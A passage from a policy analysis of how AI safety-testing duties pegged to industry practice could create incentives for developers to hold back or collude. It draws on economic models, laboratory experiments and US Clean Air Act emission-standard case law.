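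Shleifer's scheme is also open to collusion. If the five water companies agree to leave their costs at €100, each continues to receive €100 and none has to make an effort. In the formula, five firms that decide together have a joint weight of 1, so together they keep only one sixth of what they gain by improving. Each would still profit from breaking the agreement, so the agreement lasts only if they can spot and punish a defector. That is hard among thousands of hospitals and much easier among 5 to 15 AI developers that read each other's safety frameworks. The developers could even collude without talking, if each noticed that nobody else had adopted an expensive test and decided not to go first. But developers keep many of their tests secret, which makes an agreement about those tests difficult to police.

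*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports a related laboratory finding that competition in the labour market nearly eliminated strategic holding back.

The other weak point is the assumption that firms are identical. A hospital with sicker patients looks wasteful beside one with healthier patients, and paying both the same amount punishes it unfairly. Shleifer's scheme can cover firms that differ if the regulator can observe the differences and adjust for them. For AI models, a regulator can observe some relevant differences, such as whether anyone may download the model. It is much harder to know what a given test would cost a given company, or how well a test designed for one company's model works on another's.

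These models also differ from the EU Code in that Weitzman's and Shleifer's firms earn money for beating the target, whereas a developer that exceeds a state-of-the-art duty gets nothing from the duty itself. The formula gives the share of b that a leader keeps, but under a legal minimum, b has to come from something other than the duty.

### Why a leader might improve anyway

A stricter standard may benefit a company by harming its competitors. If a rule raises the company's costs by €2 million and its rivals' by €6 million, for example, the company may gain overall. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, took this idea of raising rivals' costs from earlier work by Salop and Scheffman and contrasted it with the ratchet effect.

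Puller's model has four steps. A regulator announces a standard for pollution per unit of output. Firms then invest in research that makes compliance cheaper. The regulator looks at the results and may tighten or loosen the standard to whatever now benefits society most. Finally, the firms compete for customers. A firm that innovates lowers its own compliance costs and, by prompting a stricter standard, raises its rivals' costs. But it also has to pay for the research and meet the stricter standard itself, and its rivals may learn from its work.

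With a single firm, only the ratchet effect operates. In Puller's numerical example, a regulator who could commit to a standard in advance would require a 90% cut in pollution per unit, and the firm would invest in meeting it. If the regulator can revise the standard later, the firm does no research, and the regulator requires only a 77% cut.

With two competing firms, the damage almost disappears. The required cut is 97% if the regulator can revise it and 98% if not, and the firms do nearly the same amount of research in both cases. Neither firm can safely neglect research, because the other might find a cheaper way to comply and lead the regulator to set a standard that only that other firm can meet comfortably.

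Puller gives several cases in which companies seem to have reasoned like this. DuPont, a chemical company, spent more than $400 million on substitutes for the gases that destroy the ozone layer, while smaller manufacturers were far behind. It supported the international treaty limiting those gases and announced that it would begin its own phase-out a year early. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules, which annoyed a competitor.

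The oil company Unocal developed a cleaner petrol, applied for a patent, and in June 1991 presented research results to California's air regulator without mentioning the patent. Five months later, the regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent. Courts eventually allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

These cases show that leaders sometimes want a higher standard. They are weaker evidence that the motive is common, because Puller chose them as illustrations and also lists cases that point the other way. For example, some analysts have claimed that American carmakers deliberately slowed their work on emissions technology in the 1970s to delay the rules. Puller also does not try to generalise the numerical results, which depend on the particular cost and demand functions.

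The result also depends on how unequal the firms are. When one firm's compliance costs are slightly higher than the other's, the lower-cost firm gains almost nothing from extra research, because the regulator relaxes the standard to keep the market competitive. When the gap is wide, the lower-cost firm innovates hard and drives the other out of the market. When it is wider still, the regulator abandons the standard. In 1998, American energy officials similarly worried that requiring all refrigerator makers to match the most efficient one might create an antitrust problem.

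#### How far this carries over to AI

Some of Puller's assumptions suit AI developers, which are few in number, compete hard, and under the Code face a common standard that the regulator can reinterpret. Two other assumptions fit them badly.

First, regulation in the model makes every unit of output more expensive, so a rival with high compliance costs has to charge more. Safety testing, by contrast, is mostly a cost per model and hardly changes the cost of serving one more customer. So if a testing duty hurts a rival, it probably does so more through delay than through expense. For example, if the leader can run a demanding test in one week and its rival needs six, the rival's model reaches customers five weeks later.

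The other difficulty is that the leader has to stay ahead. In Puller's model, research falls steadily as more of each firm's technology leaks to the other, and it stops once four fifths leaks. Eder and colleagues want a method to count as state of the art only if outsiders can verify it and other providers can adopt it. This is sensible, but the disclosure needed to make a method an obligation for everyone is also a leak, and it removes much of the inventor's advantage. The inventor keeps only the advantages that rivals cannot copy from a published description, such as spare computing power, in-house tools and experienced staff. Large developers have more of all three, so the motive to raise rivals' costs is likely to be strongest where the rivals are small.

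#### Reputation and the cost of accidents

Customers may also pay for safety. If a hospital prefers to buy from the developer with the best safety record, that developer has a reason to exceed the minimum whatever its rivals do. This works for qualities that buyers can see and benefit from, such as whether an assistant keeps patient files private. It works less well for testing whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, because the hospital can't judge the test and most of the harm from an attack would fall on others.

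Accidents and the lawsuits that follow them give a developer a further reason to be careful. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) calculated how strong that reason must be when developers are racing. In their model, unsafe developers avoid the cost of precautions and move s times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy pays best.

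In a short race for a very large prize, only speed and survival matter. If everyone is unsafe, the prize arrives s times sooner, but each developer keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Universal safety is therefore better for the developers as a group when s(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe conduct spreads only under a stricter condition. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, both multiplied by s(1 − p). Safe conduct spreads only if the sum of the safe developer's payoffs, ½, is greater than the sum of the unsafe developer's, 1½ × s(1 − p), which means p > 1 − 1/(3s).

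If cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the chance of losing everything by cutting corners is between them, all developers would be better off if all were careful, but carelessness still spreads. Few developers can believe that skipping a test gives them a 78% chance of losing everything, so fear of accidents alone looks too weak to keep a leader careful in a race of this kind.

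Han and colleagues also included developers that start out safe and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round, much like a company that only ever matches its peers. In the short race, adding these copiers did not change the threshold for safe conduct. In a long race, where steady income matters more than the final prize, safe developers and copiers both did better than unsafe ones. Copiers did better than consistently safe developers when others rarely found out about unsafe conduct. Matching one's peers can therefore sustain safety among developers who expect to be in business together for a long time, but it gives little protection if they all expect the race to end soon.

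The model leaves out harm to people outside the race, so the range in which society needs more caution than developers will choose is wider than 33% to 78%.

### Settling early for a low level

A leading firm can also influence a standard before it is set. *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998) models two firms, one with a better product than the other, and a regulator about to set a minimum quality.

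If the regulator moves first, the standard forces the weaker firm to improve, and the better firm also improves to stay ahead. Prices fall because the products are now more alike, and society gains while the firms' profits shrink. But if the better firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator acts, the regulator chooses a weaker standard and society loses.

Part of the reason is that a strict minimum normally raises the quality of both firms. Once the leader has fixed its quality, a strict minimum can raise only the laggard's, so the regulator gets less for the same cost. The leader knows this and settles for a lower quality than it would otherwise have chosen. In the five-company example, a firm capable of 60 points might publicly build its whole process around 50, hoping the regulator will then require 35 from everyone instead of 45. The published version, *Quality leadership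 when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (2000), concludes that voluntary self-regulation may do less good than it appears to, and warns against long delays between a law and the standards that carry it out.

Such a delay occurred in the EU, where some developers had safety frameworks before the Code existed. Under a peer-relative standard, the leader's task would be even simpler, because the leader's own modest practice would directly affect the required level and the leader would not have to persuade a regulator.

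The model's central assumption, that the leader cannot easily reverse its commitment, fits AI poorly, though. A factory built for one kind of engine is hard to change, but Anthropic has shown that a developer can rewrite its safety framework when competition gets tougher. A regulator who knows this need not treat the leader's present level as fixed. The model also assumes that buyers value quality, and it is doubtful that they value most tests of large-scale risk.

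Economists disagree about whether a minimum standard raises the leading firm's quality. Farzin and Akao (2013), in *Environmental quality in a differentiated duopoly facing a minimum quality standard*, found that a standard of intermediate strictness can force the high-cost firm to improve while the low-cost firm, the leader, reduces its quality. In that case, the gap between the firms narrows partly because the leader gets worse. The outcome depends on how closely the products substitute for each other, how far the firms' costs differ and how they share the market.

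### Fixed minimum standards for AI

A fixed standard avoids the ratchet effect because a company's actions this year don't change what the law requires of it next year. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) explores other problems with fixed standards, using the case of two companies, a generalist and a specialist. The generalist builds a general-purpose model and makes it safe to some degree. The specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice, and can make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. A regulator may impose a minimum level of safety on either company or both.

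Their main finding is that a weak minimum on the specialist alone can make the product less safe. In a small example with their basic cost functions, each point of safety brings in €1 million, which the companies split equally, and a company that adds x points pays €0.01 million times x². Without regulation, each company adds 25 points, for a total of 50, and earns €18.75 million.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 45 points, fewer than the 50 the product already has. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 45 with or without its help, so it stops spending on safety. It collects half of €45 million, or €22.5 million, which is more than it had before. The specialist adds all 45 points and is left with €2.25 million. The product's safety falls from 50 points to 45. In this example, any minimum between 37.5 and 50 on the specialist alone has the same kind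 of effect. A minimum of 60 would raise safety, but the generalist would still leave most of the work to the specialist, who would make no profit.

If the regulator instead requires 30 points from the generalist and 60 in the final product, each company adds 30 points and earns €21 million. Safety and both companies' profits rise. Each company had been holding back because it paid the full cost of its own safety work but got only half of the revenue, and the two minimums let each rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues also allow the companies to bargain over the revenue split, and find that the backfiring effect persists across a wide range of settings.

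The same example shows that a peer-relative standard has no effect when every company does nothing for safety. Suppose there are five generalists, each with its own specialists, and the regulator has set the weak minimum of 45 for the specialists only. All five generalists then do nothing for safety. Requiring them to at least match the median, the mean or even the best generalist changes nothing, because the best generalist also does nothing. A fixed minimum of 30 would make them act. A moving standard needs at least one company to start from a decent level, and where incentives push every company to zero, only a fixed standard or an absolute risk limit provides that starting level.

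The EU Code puts its testing duties on the developers of general-purpose models, so it avoids the mistake of regulating only specialists. It is less certain how far the rest of the economic model applies. The model has a single generalist, so it leaves out competition between developers. It also assumes that safety earns money, and that the regulator can measure safety and punish every shortfall. If AI regulators could do that, they would have much less reason to rely on the phrase "state of the art".

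### Conditions for an upward ratchet

In all of these models, improvement beyond the current best depends on something other than the duty to match it. A firm may improve because customers will pay for it, because it hurts rivals, or because it prevents an expensive accident. People outside the industry may also invent the better method. For AI, outside invention is the most dependable of these sources, because a university group does not lose money when its test becomes compulsory. Puller makes a similar point about single-firm industries, where the incentive to suppress innovation may justify public funding for research.

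When improvement has to come from the companies themselves, the leader must keep enough of the gain to cover its costs. A regulator can arrange this by raising the required level slowly, by basing it on what many companies do, or by paying for new methods directly. A grace period for the inventor would work only if its rivals had to comply at once. As the table showed, the first two remedies also slow down the laggards, so the regulator must decide how much delay in their catching up to accept in order to encourage the leader's future improvements.

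The companies must also be unable to coordinate. Puller cites Yao's model of car emissions, in which an industry that makes research decisions jointly has a reason to invest too little if the regulator doesn't know what it could achieve. Puller is not very concerned about joint research projects if members can also work on their own, since each must then allow for the possibility that a rival will make a discovery independently. The same would apply to AI developers that design tests together.

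Finally, the required level must not fall when practice does. Theory gives reasons both for and against such a non-regression rule. One reason for it is that it removes the reward for failure. In Puller's single-firm case, the firm avoided research because doing so led the regulator to lower the standard from 90% to 77%. If the regulator had been unable to lower it, the firm would probably have done the research.

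But a non-regression rule also makes a single outstanding effort very expensive. The firm in the earlier example earns €100,000 for one extra unit and sets its own target. Normally the target rises by half a unit and then drifts back. Under a non-regression rule it stays up, which costs the firm €50,000 every year afterwards, a present value of €500,000. If trying an unusually thorough test on one model committed a developer to that standard permanently, it would be foolish to try the test just to see whether it was worthwhile. A regulator could reduce this cost by counting only methods that a company has kept up over several releases, or that outsiders have shown to work, but the standard would then rise more slowly.

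## Laboratory experiments on rising targets and comparison with peers

Holding back is hard to detect in a real company, because usually only the company knows what it could have done. In a laboratory, experimenters can assign each participant an ability, or measure how well people perform when nothing depends on the result, and then see how much performance drops once a good result makes the next target harder.

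### Targets set by one's own results

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, tested rising targets in China with students and with managers who had experienced such targets at work. Some participants played planners and others played firms. According to the summary in Cardella and Depew's *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016), the game had two periods, and each firm had either high or low productivity. A high-productivity firm that produced a lot in the first period revealed its productivity, and the planner could then set it a harder target. Such firms tended to produce less in the first period than would have been most profitable if there had been no second period.

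If all the strong firms had done so, they would have looked just like weak ones and the planners would have learned nothing. Play moved gradually towards that outcome but did not quite reach it. Paying participants five times as much made strategic play more common at the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and managers, instead of neutral labels, made participants who were managers by profession play more strategically but hardly affected the students.

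People apparently have to learn to hold back, so a regulator who sees no sign of it in the first year of a new rule has little reason to think it won't happen later. The managers' reaction also suggests that experiments with students may understate the problem, since compliance staff at an AI company would recognise the situation immediately.

Whether people hold back also depends on what they expect the target-setter to do. Cardella and Depew describe a 1998 experiment in which Chaudhuri found hardly any holding back, and most participants showed their true ability in the first period. But the participants who set the quotas seldom raised them for those who had done well, so doing well carried little risk of a higher quota. A regulator that never updated its view of the state of the art might see the same openness but gain nothing from it.

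In a simulated labour market, Charness and colleagues did find substantial holding back. Workers had high or low ability and chose high or low output. An employer then decided how much to charge the worker, in effect a rent for the job. Many able workers chose low output at first to avoid the higher rent. This almost disappeared when Charness and colleagues introduced competition among workers and among employers, probably because a worker who can go elsewhere has less to fear from a greedy employer and something to gain from showing ability. An AI developer in Europe can't switch to another AI Office. Competition would protect it in the same way only if customers rewarded visibly thorough testing, which they mostly can't do for tests of large-scale risks.

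In an experiment closer to ordinary work, Cardella and Depew had 229 people at Texas Tech University stuff and seal fundraising letters, which the university's alumni association actually sent out. Everyone worked for two ten-minute periods and earned 20 cents a letter in the first. In the control group, the rate stayed at 20 cents. In the second group, anyone who completed more than 29 letters in the first period would earn only 10 cents a letter in the second. About three quarters of people could complete more than 29 if they tried. Someone able to complete 35 letters in the first period and 45 in the second would earn $11.50 by working as fast as possible in both, but $14.80 by stopping at 29 in the first.

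The control group averaged 34.6 letters in the first period and the second group 29.4. More than a third of the second group stopped at exactly 28 or 29, compared with one person in 42 in the control group.

Holding back also made people worse at the job. In the second period, this group averaged 39.8 letters. Another group, which had worked normally at first and then had everyone's rate cut to 10 cents, still averaged 43.6, so lower pay cannot explain the gap. Cardella and Depew attribute the loss, at least 9%, to missed practice. An AI developer that avoids a demanding test so as not to set a precedent would likewise miss the chance to get good at running it.

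Some support comes from outside the laboratory. Cardella and Depew cite a field experiment by Bellemare and Shearer at a tree-planting firm, where workers planted less during a trial period if low output might earn them a higher rate later.

### A shared target, with and without talk

Cardella and Depew also put people into groups of seven. Everyone's rate fell to 10 cents if four or more of the seven completed more than 29 letters, that is, if the group's median exceeded 29. The condition therefore closely resembles the rule "at least the median".

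Only one or two people in a typical group were too slow to pass 29, so two or three faster workers had to slow down to save the rate for all seven. Each could hope that somebody else would slow down instead. In another version, the seven first had three minutes to talk while the experimenter was out of the room. They then worked behind partitions and the experimenter counted the letters privately, so nobody could find out who had kept to an agreement.

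| What decided the later rate | People | Average letters, first period | Completed 29 or fewer | Completed 28 or 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 42 | 34.6 | 24% | 2% |
| Own output | 45 | 29.4 | 71% | 36% |
| Output of the group of seven | 42 | 33.5 | 29% | 10% |
| Output of the group of seven, after a talk | 49 | 31.7 | 53% | 37% |

With a shared target and no talk, people worked about as hard as the control group. After a talk, many stopped at 28 or 29. The drop in the average is statistically weak, but the evidence for clustering just under the limit is stronger. On average, about 3.7 people per group stayed at or below 29, and four were needed to keep the rate from changing.

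A short conversation persuaded many people to give up money in the first period for the group's sake, even though nobody could spot or punish cheats. Cardella and Depew caution that their rule may have made this easier than a rule based on the group's average or total would have, because each person knew exactly where to stop.

They conclude that firms that fear antitrust law are unlikely to plan together how little to innovate. An industry may therefore hold back less than theory predicts when a regulator judges it as a whole. That is plausible for manufacturers facing an emissions limit, but less reassuring for AI developers, who have good and lawful reasons to discuss safety testing with each other.

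### Whose results set the yardstick

In Cardella and Depew's experiment, the workers all faced the same consequences. Yardstick competition instead makes firms compete with each other, but in one experiment many pairs of participants still settled on low effort without communicating.

Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004), in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, paired students at Tilburg University for 50 rounds. Each student ran a local monopoly and chose its unit cost, and a formula then capped its price. High costs represented slack, for which students earned a bonus. The bonus was largest at a cost of 20, while the best cost for society was 4. The price cap was the other firm's cost in 16 pairs and the average of the two firms' costs in the other 13.

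In theory, the first rule is better because a firm that cuts its costs keeps the whole saving. Firms that maximize only their own profit in each round should choose a cost of 4 under that rule and about 13 under the average rule. In the laboratory, the first rule did worse. Both firms in a pair chose a cost of 20 in an average of 27 of the 50 rounds, compared with 11 under the average rule. Society got 76% of the possible benefit under the first rule and 88% under the average rule.

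The payoffs explain much of this, because a scheme that leaves competing firms with low earnings gives them a strong reason to stop competing. Under the first rule, two competing firms earned 144 points each per round, while two firms that both chose 20 earned 400 each. Under the average rule, competing firms already earned 353 each, so they had much less to gain by not competing.

The students reached this outcome by reacting to each other's last move. Under the first rule, the better-performing firm, which had the lower cost, raised its cost in the next round 58% of the time, while the worse firm lowered its cost 43% of the time. The better firm's cost rose by 2.7 on average and the worse firm's fell by 2.1. The gap closed more because the better firm slackened than because the worse firm improved, so a regulator who watched only the gap would have mistaken this for success.

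Shleifer favoured leaving a firm out of its own target. The Tilburg result is evidence against this, but a later experiment weakens that evidence. In *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015) had students at Groningen play a similar game for at least 20 rounds, with an anonymous chat before each round. In the first part of the experiment, 132 students played in pairs, with one firm twice the size of the other. A price of 12 gave the firms their best joint result.

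| Price cap | Price if firms do not cooperate | Average price in the experiment | Rounds in which both firms chose 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the best firm | 12 (lower prices also possible) | 11.65 | 92% |
| Plain average of both firms | 6 | 10.99 | 71% |
| Average weighted by size | 6.67 | 10.76 | 43% |
| Cost of the other firm | 1 | 9.80 | 56% |

The rule based on the best firm did worst, and an example shows why. Suppose both firms have a cost of 9. If one cuts its cost to 8, the cap falls to 8 for both, so that firm keeps none of the saving and has to work harder. If it lets its cost rise to 10, the cap stays at 9 and it loses money. Neither firm gains by changing its cost alone. The same is true at any level up to 12, and the firms earn the most at 12.

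This makes the 92% hard to interpret, as Dijkstra and colleagues acknowledge, because selfish firms could end up at a price of 12 without any agreement. Consumers would pay the same price either way. *Samenspanning bij maatstafconcurrentie* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2013), an earlier summary for Dutch economists, had predicted a price of 1 under this rule and counted the whole difference as collusion.

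In the Groningen experiment, the leading firm had no motive to improve, which is evidence about the leader's motive under an AI rule of the form "at least the best". The experiment is not evidence about laggards, because a firm that fell behind the best firm only lost money, whereas a legal duty would require it to catch up.

### How many firms, and how alike

The second part of the Groningen experiment compared two of the rules, using 423 students in groups of two or three firms, some equal in size and some not. The average price was 9.71 when the cap left out a firm's own cost and 10.32 when it was the size-weighted average of all firms' costs, a modest difference that is only weakly significant. Full collusion was equally common under both rules, at 53% of rounds. With two equal firms, as in the Tilburg experiment, leaving out a firm's own cost produced slightly higher prices, but the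 difference could easily be chance. The case against Shleifer's recommendation therefore depends on a rather special situation, a market with two firms of equal size.

Similarity between the firms mattered more. Under the weighted average, equal firms colluded fully in 64% of rounds and unequal firms in 45%. The payoffs again help explain the difference. In the pair where one firm was twice as large, the smaller firm earned exactly as much by competing as by colluding, because the larger firm's high cost kept the average up. The smaller firm therefore had no financial reason to collude, though it did so in 43% of rounds.

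The effect of the number of firms is less clear. Three equal firms colluded fully in 72% of rounds and two equal firms in 56%, although most people would expect less collusion with more firms. The Dutch summary of the experiment reported no significant effect of the number of firms on collusion. The published version, *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2017), concluded that adding equal firms may make collusion easier, and by more than its theory predicted. These results do not support conclusions about 5 or 15 firms, since the Dutch summary notes that cartel experiments with more than three players find almost no collusion.

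These findings had a practical use in the Netherlands, where about eight regional companies of very different sizes ran the gas and electricity grids. A committee had advised merging them into three to five similar ones, partly to make supervision easier. Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder warned that similar companies would also find it easier to collude, and that customers could pay more as a result.

Regulators of AI face the same trade-off, although they cannot choose the companies. The EU Code covers developers ranging from Google to much smaller firms such as Mistral AI. This difference in size makes it unfair to hold them all to the same testing budget, but it probably also makes a tacit agreement among them harder to sustain.

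### Letting competitors talk

Every group in Groningen could chat, so that experiment cannot isolate the effect of chatting. But its pairs of equal firms can be roughly compared with those in Tilburg, which could not chat. When the cap was the other firm's cost, pairs colluded perfectly in about 55% of rounds in Tilburg and 74% in Groningen. When the cap was the average, they did so in 23% and 56%. The two games differed in other ways, including their length and payoffs, so this is only weak evidence that chat increased collusion, but it agrees with the cleaner comparison in the envelope experiment.

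Letting companies talk only about safety research might still lead to uncompetitive prices. In the laboratory experiments of Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues (2024), *Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices*, legal cooperation in one market could lead firms to set uncompetitive prices in another. This was most likely when competition was moderate.

This matters for the signatories' taskforce under the EU Code. Banning companies from discussing safety research there would do more harm than good, since developers learn about dangers from each other. It would be safer to include independent experts, who lose nothing when an expensive test becomes standard and can object if every company says the test is unnecessary.

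### How AI developers differ from the participants

Participants earned about $14 in the envelope-stuffing experiment and €16 in Groningen. An AI developer deciding whether to reveal a costly test has far more at stake, and the Chinese results suggest that higher stakes make people behave strategically sooner. But many people who test AI models for a living care whether the models are dangerous and may refuse to do the job badly, whereas a student who stuffs too few envelopes harms nobody.

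The experiments also gave participants almost no chance to invent better methods. Some of the envelope stuffers rearranged their desks or worked in assembly-line fashion, but they kept these techniques to themselves. In Tilburg and Groningen, students only picked a number. No participant could discover a better method that rivals then had to adopt, so the experiments cannot test Puller's argument that companies innovate to raise each other's costs. Outsiders, like the university group with its training method, also could not publish something that raised the target regardless of what participants wanted.

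Cardella and Depew chose envelope stuffing partly because there is essentially no good or bad way to do it, so a count captures the whole performance. A count of safety tests would not, because a developer could hold back by running as many tests as its rivals but making them less searching. A developer can also sometimes run an excellent test and keep it secret, whereas people in the laboratory who wanted an easier target had to do worse work. Secrecy is bad for the standard, but it is better for safety than worse testing because the developer at least knows what its model can do.

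Finally, most of the regulators in these experiments were formulas that used each result without any check on whether the participant could have done better. A human inspector in Texas would have found it odd that so many people stopped at 28 or 29. A developer that limits its testing to stay just under its own threshold for stronger safeguards, say with 39 solved hacking tasks when the threshold is 40, would produce a similar pattern. The AI Office could start its own evaluations with such cases. No participant in these experiments faced such a check, so the results don't show how much participants would still hold back if they did.

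## Pollution law: standards copied from the best-controlled plants

Under the American Clean Air Act, regulators base emission limits for factories on what the cleanest factories of the same kind emit. Inspectors have enforced these limits, and lawyers have contested them, since the 1990s. Unlike the laboratory games, this history shows how regulators and courts treat a peer-relative standard once it is law.

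Until 1990, the Act instead required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on toxic air pollutants that protected public health with an ample margin of safety, regardless of what other plants achieved. Congress thought the agency had regulated far too few chemicals this way, so it listed nearly 200 pollutants itself and told EPA to start from what the best plants achieve, which engineers can measure without first deciding how much of a chemical is safe. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that hears challenges to these rules, described the aim as making polluters "at least as clean as their peers".

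### How the best plants' emissions become a limit

EPA sorts polluters into categories, such as cement works or pulp mills, and collects emissions data. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act (*Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*) then sets how strict the limits must be. Limits for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average that the best-performing 12 percent achieve, and limits for new plants must at least match what the best-controlled similar plant achieves.

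In a made-up example, an industry has 50 plants that emit mercury. The six cleanest emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 grams per tonne of product, and the other 44 emit between 8 and 60. Those six are 12 percent of the plants and average 4 grams, so EPA may not set a limit above 4 for existing plants or above 2 for new ones. In practice it may add a little for normal fluctuation, since a plant has to meet the limit every day. A limit of 4 would require 46 of the 50 plants to cut their emissions, including two of the cleanest six. Lawyers call the 4 grams a "floor" because it is the least strict limit EPA may set, even though it is the most that a plant may emit.

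EPA must then ask whether a lower limit is achievable, and at this stage it must consider cost. If a filter could bring every plant down to 3 grams at a reasonable price, the limit becomes 3 grams.

Averaging the best plants can only make the others catch up. In a 2004 ruling on copper smelters (vLex), the judges said the idea was to make all plants clean up at least to the level their best peers had shown to be possible. The cost-weighing step can go further, because EPA then considers methods that may not be in use yet, as the court explained in a ruling on PVC factories (FindLaw). If a laboratory had developed a filter that cut emissions to 1 gram, EPA could consider it at this step, even though the average of the best six plants would not reflect it.

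When EPA averages the best 12 percent, one clause makes it leave out plants that first reached the lowest achievable rate within 18 months before it proposes the limit or 30 months before it issues the final version. Suppose the plant emitting 2 grams fitted its filters last year. EPA drops it from the average, the plant emitting 8 grams takes its place among the best six, and the limit for existing plants loosens from 4 grams to 5. The owner of the cleanest plant therefore needn't worry that its new filters will immediately tighten everyone's limit, including its own. But it also can't use them to raise its rivals' costs, which was the motive in Puller's model.

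For categories with fewer than 30 plants, EPA averages the best five instead. Among the 5 to 15 AI developers that the EU Code's drafters expected, the best five would make up between a third of the field and all of it. With only five developers, the standard would be the average of the whole field.

### "Achieved" and "achievable"

EPA repeatedly issued rules that tried to soften the minimum, and judges sent them back. The D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2007 decision on brick and ceramics kilns, reviews the earlier disputes and decides a new one.

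In the first dispute, EPA had set no limit for some pollutants from cement plants because no plant used equipment to control them. The court held in 2000 that every listed pollutant needs a limit. Some plants will emit less than others even if nobody is trying, and the statute bases the limit on what the best plants achieve, intentionally or not.

The next dispute was about incinerators for hazardous waste. EPA had taken the best 12 percent of plants, found which control equipment the middle one used, and set the limit at the emissions of the worst plant with that equipment. In the invented industry, suppose the middle plants of the best six use a certain filter, and so do 15 others, the dirtiest of which emits 20 grams. EPA's method would give a limit of 20 grams instead of 4. The agency argued that every plant with the right equipment had to be able to meet the limit. In 2001 the court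 ruled that the minimum depends on what the best plants actually achieve.

EPA first based its proposed limit for large brick kilns on the best pollution-control equipment in use. Companies objected that one kind of device produced waste water that many kilns had no sewer to take, and that other kinds would disrupt production. EPA then removed those devices from its ranking and based the limit on the next best. The judges threw out all the standards because EPA had in effect redefined "best performing" as "performing at a level everyone can reach". They also rejected its argument that a kiln near cleaner clay was merely lucky, although kilns can't move and hauling clay over long distances is impractical.

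This strictness may leave some owners with limits they have no practical way to meet, but it also stops industry from getting the minimum lowered by arguing that compliance is too expensive. The criteria of availability and proportionality that Eder and colleagues propose for the EU Code would instead give the AI Office much of the discretion that American judges took away from EPA. They would also let AI developers argue, as the brickmakers did, that the best method doesn't suit them. Sometimes the developers would be right, because a test that relies on reading a model's written reasoning, for example, is of little use for a model that doesn't write any.

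The 12 percent rule also depends on comparable measurements, which hardly exist for AI. A gram of mercury is the same at every plant, whereas two developers' hacking tests may differ in difficulty, tools and time allowed. When emissions can't sensibly be measured, the Act allows EPA to prescribe working practices instead. EPA did this for boilers that are starting up or shutting down, and the D.C. Circuit (2018) accepted it. But practices are harder to rank than emissions, and a regulator has to rank plants to identify the best 12 percent.

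### What the eight-year reviews have done

EPA must review each standard at least every eight years and revise it "as necessary", taking account of developments in practices, processes and control technologies. This duty could make the standards progressively stricter, but the results have been uneven.

EPA regulated the furnaces and kilns of pulp mills in 2001 and did not finish its first review until 2017, after environmental groups sued and a judge set a deadline. Every manufacturer had answered the agency's request for data in 2011, so missing responses did not cause the delay. The new rule still set no limits for several toxic pollutants. In *Louisiana Environmental Action Network v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020), the D.C. Circuit held that a review has to cover every listed pollutant that the plants emit, but left the incomplete rule in force in the meantime.

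The review of lead smelter standards was more productive. The 2012 revision cut allowable emissions by 90% from the 1995 limits, according to Justia's *Assoc. of Battery Recyclers v. EPA, et al* (2013). Actual emissions may have fallen by less, because a smelter already far below its old limit had less to cut.

In the lawsuit over that revision, environmental groups argued that the 12 percent rule required EPA to recalculate the average of the best plants whenever it revised a standard. The court disagreed, and according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Association of Battery Recyclers, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, EPA also did not have to tighten the limits further in response to two kinds of high-performance filter. EPA therefore has to apply the formula only once for each category. If the best six plants in the invented industry get down to 1 gram over the next eight years,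 the limit can stay at 3 unless the agency judges a change necessary.

#### A limit that fell back

Governments can differ a great deal on what is necessary, as they have over toxic emissions from coal-fired power plants, which EPA first limited in 2012. EPA estimates that power plants emitted about 86% less mercury in 2017 than in 2010, partly because utilities burned less coal and more gas. EPA reviewed the limits in 2020 and left them unchanged. In 2024, under a different president, it lowered the limit on filterable particulate matter, the particles that a filter can catch, from 0.030 to 0.010 pounds per million British thermal units of heat. EPA uses these particles as a proxy for toxic metals such as arsenic and lead. It repealed that change in February 2026, returning the limit to 0.030 (EPA, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants*, 2026).

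EPA had found that 93% of the industry already met the 2024 limit, and it wanted the few plants with outdated or poorly working controls to catch up. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) explains how the agency justified going back. Removing each remaining pound of pollution would cost more than EPA had accepted in earlier reviews, and the highest remaining cancer risk from these metals was only 0.3 in a million. EPA agreed that most plants were doing better than the law required, but said this did not make the expense reasonable. It also used their good results as a reason to drop a requirement for continuous monitoring.

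Hart-Curran points out that earlier administrations had kept the questions of risk and technology apart. The Act has a separate, one-time check of the health risk that remains after the first standard, and the technology review is supposed to identify better equipment that has become available. EPA now treats a low remaining risk as a reason to require less under the technology review. The argument has some force, since there is little point in spending millions to remove an already tiny danger. But the repeal also loosened the mercury limit for plants burning lignite, a low-grade coal, and EPA itself expected the repeal to raise mercury emissions by 23% in 2030. The agency put no monetary value on the harm to health. A coalition of 20 environmental and health organisations sued in March 2026, according to JD Supra's *EPA Rolls Back Power Plant Air Toxics Updates*.

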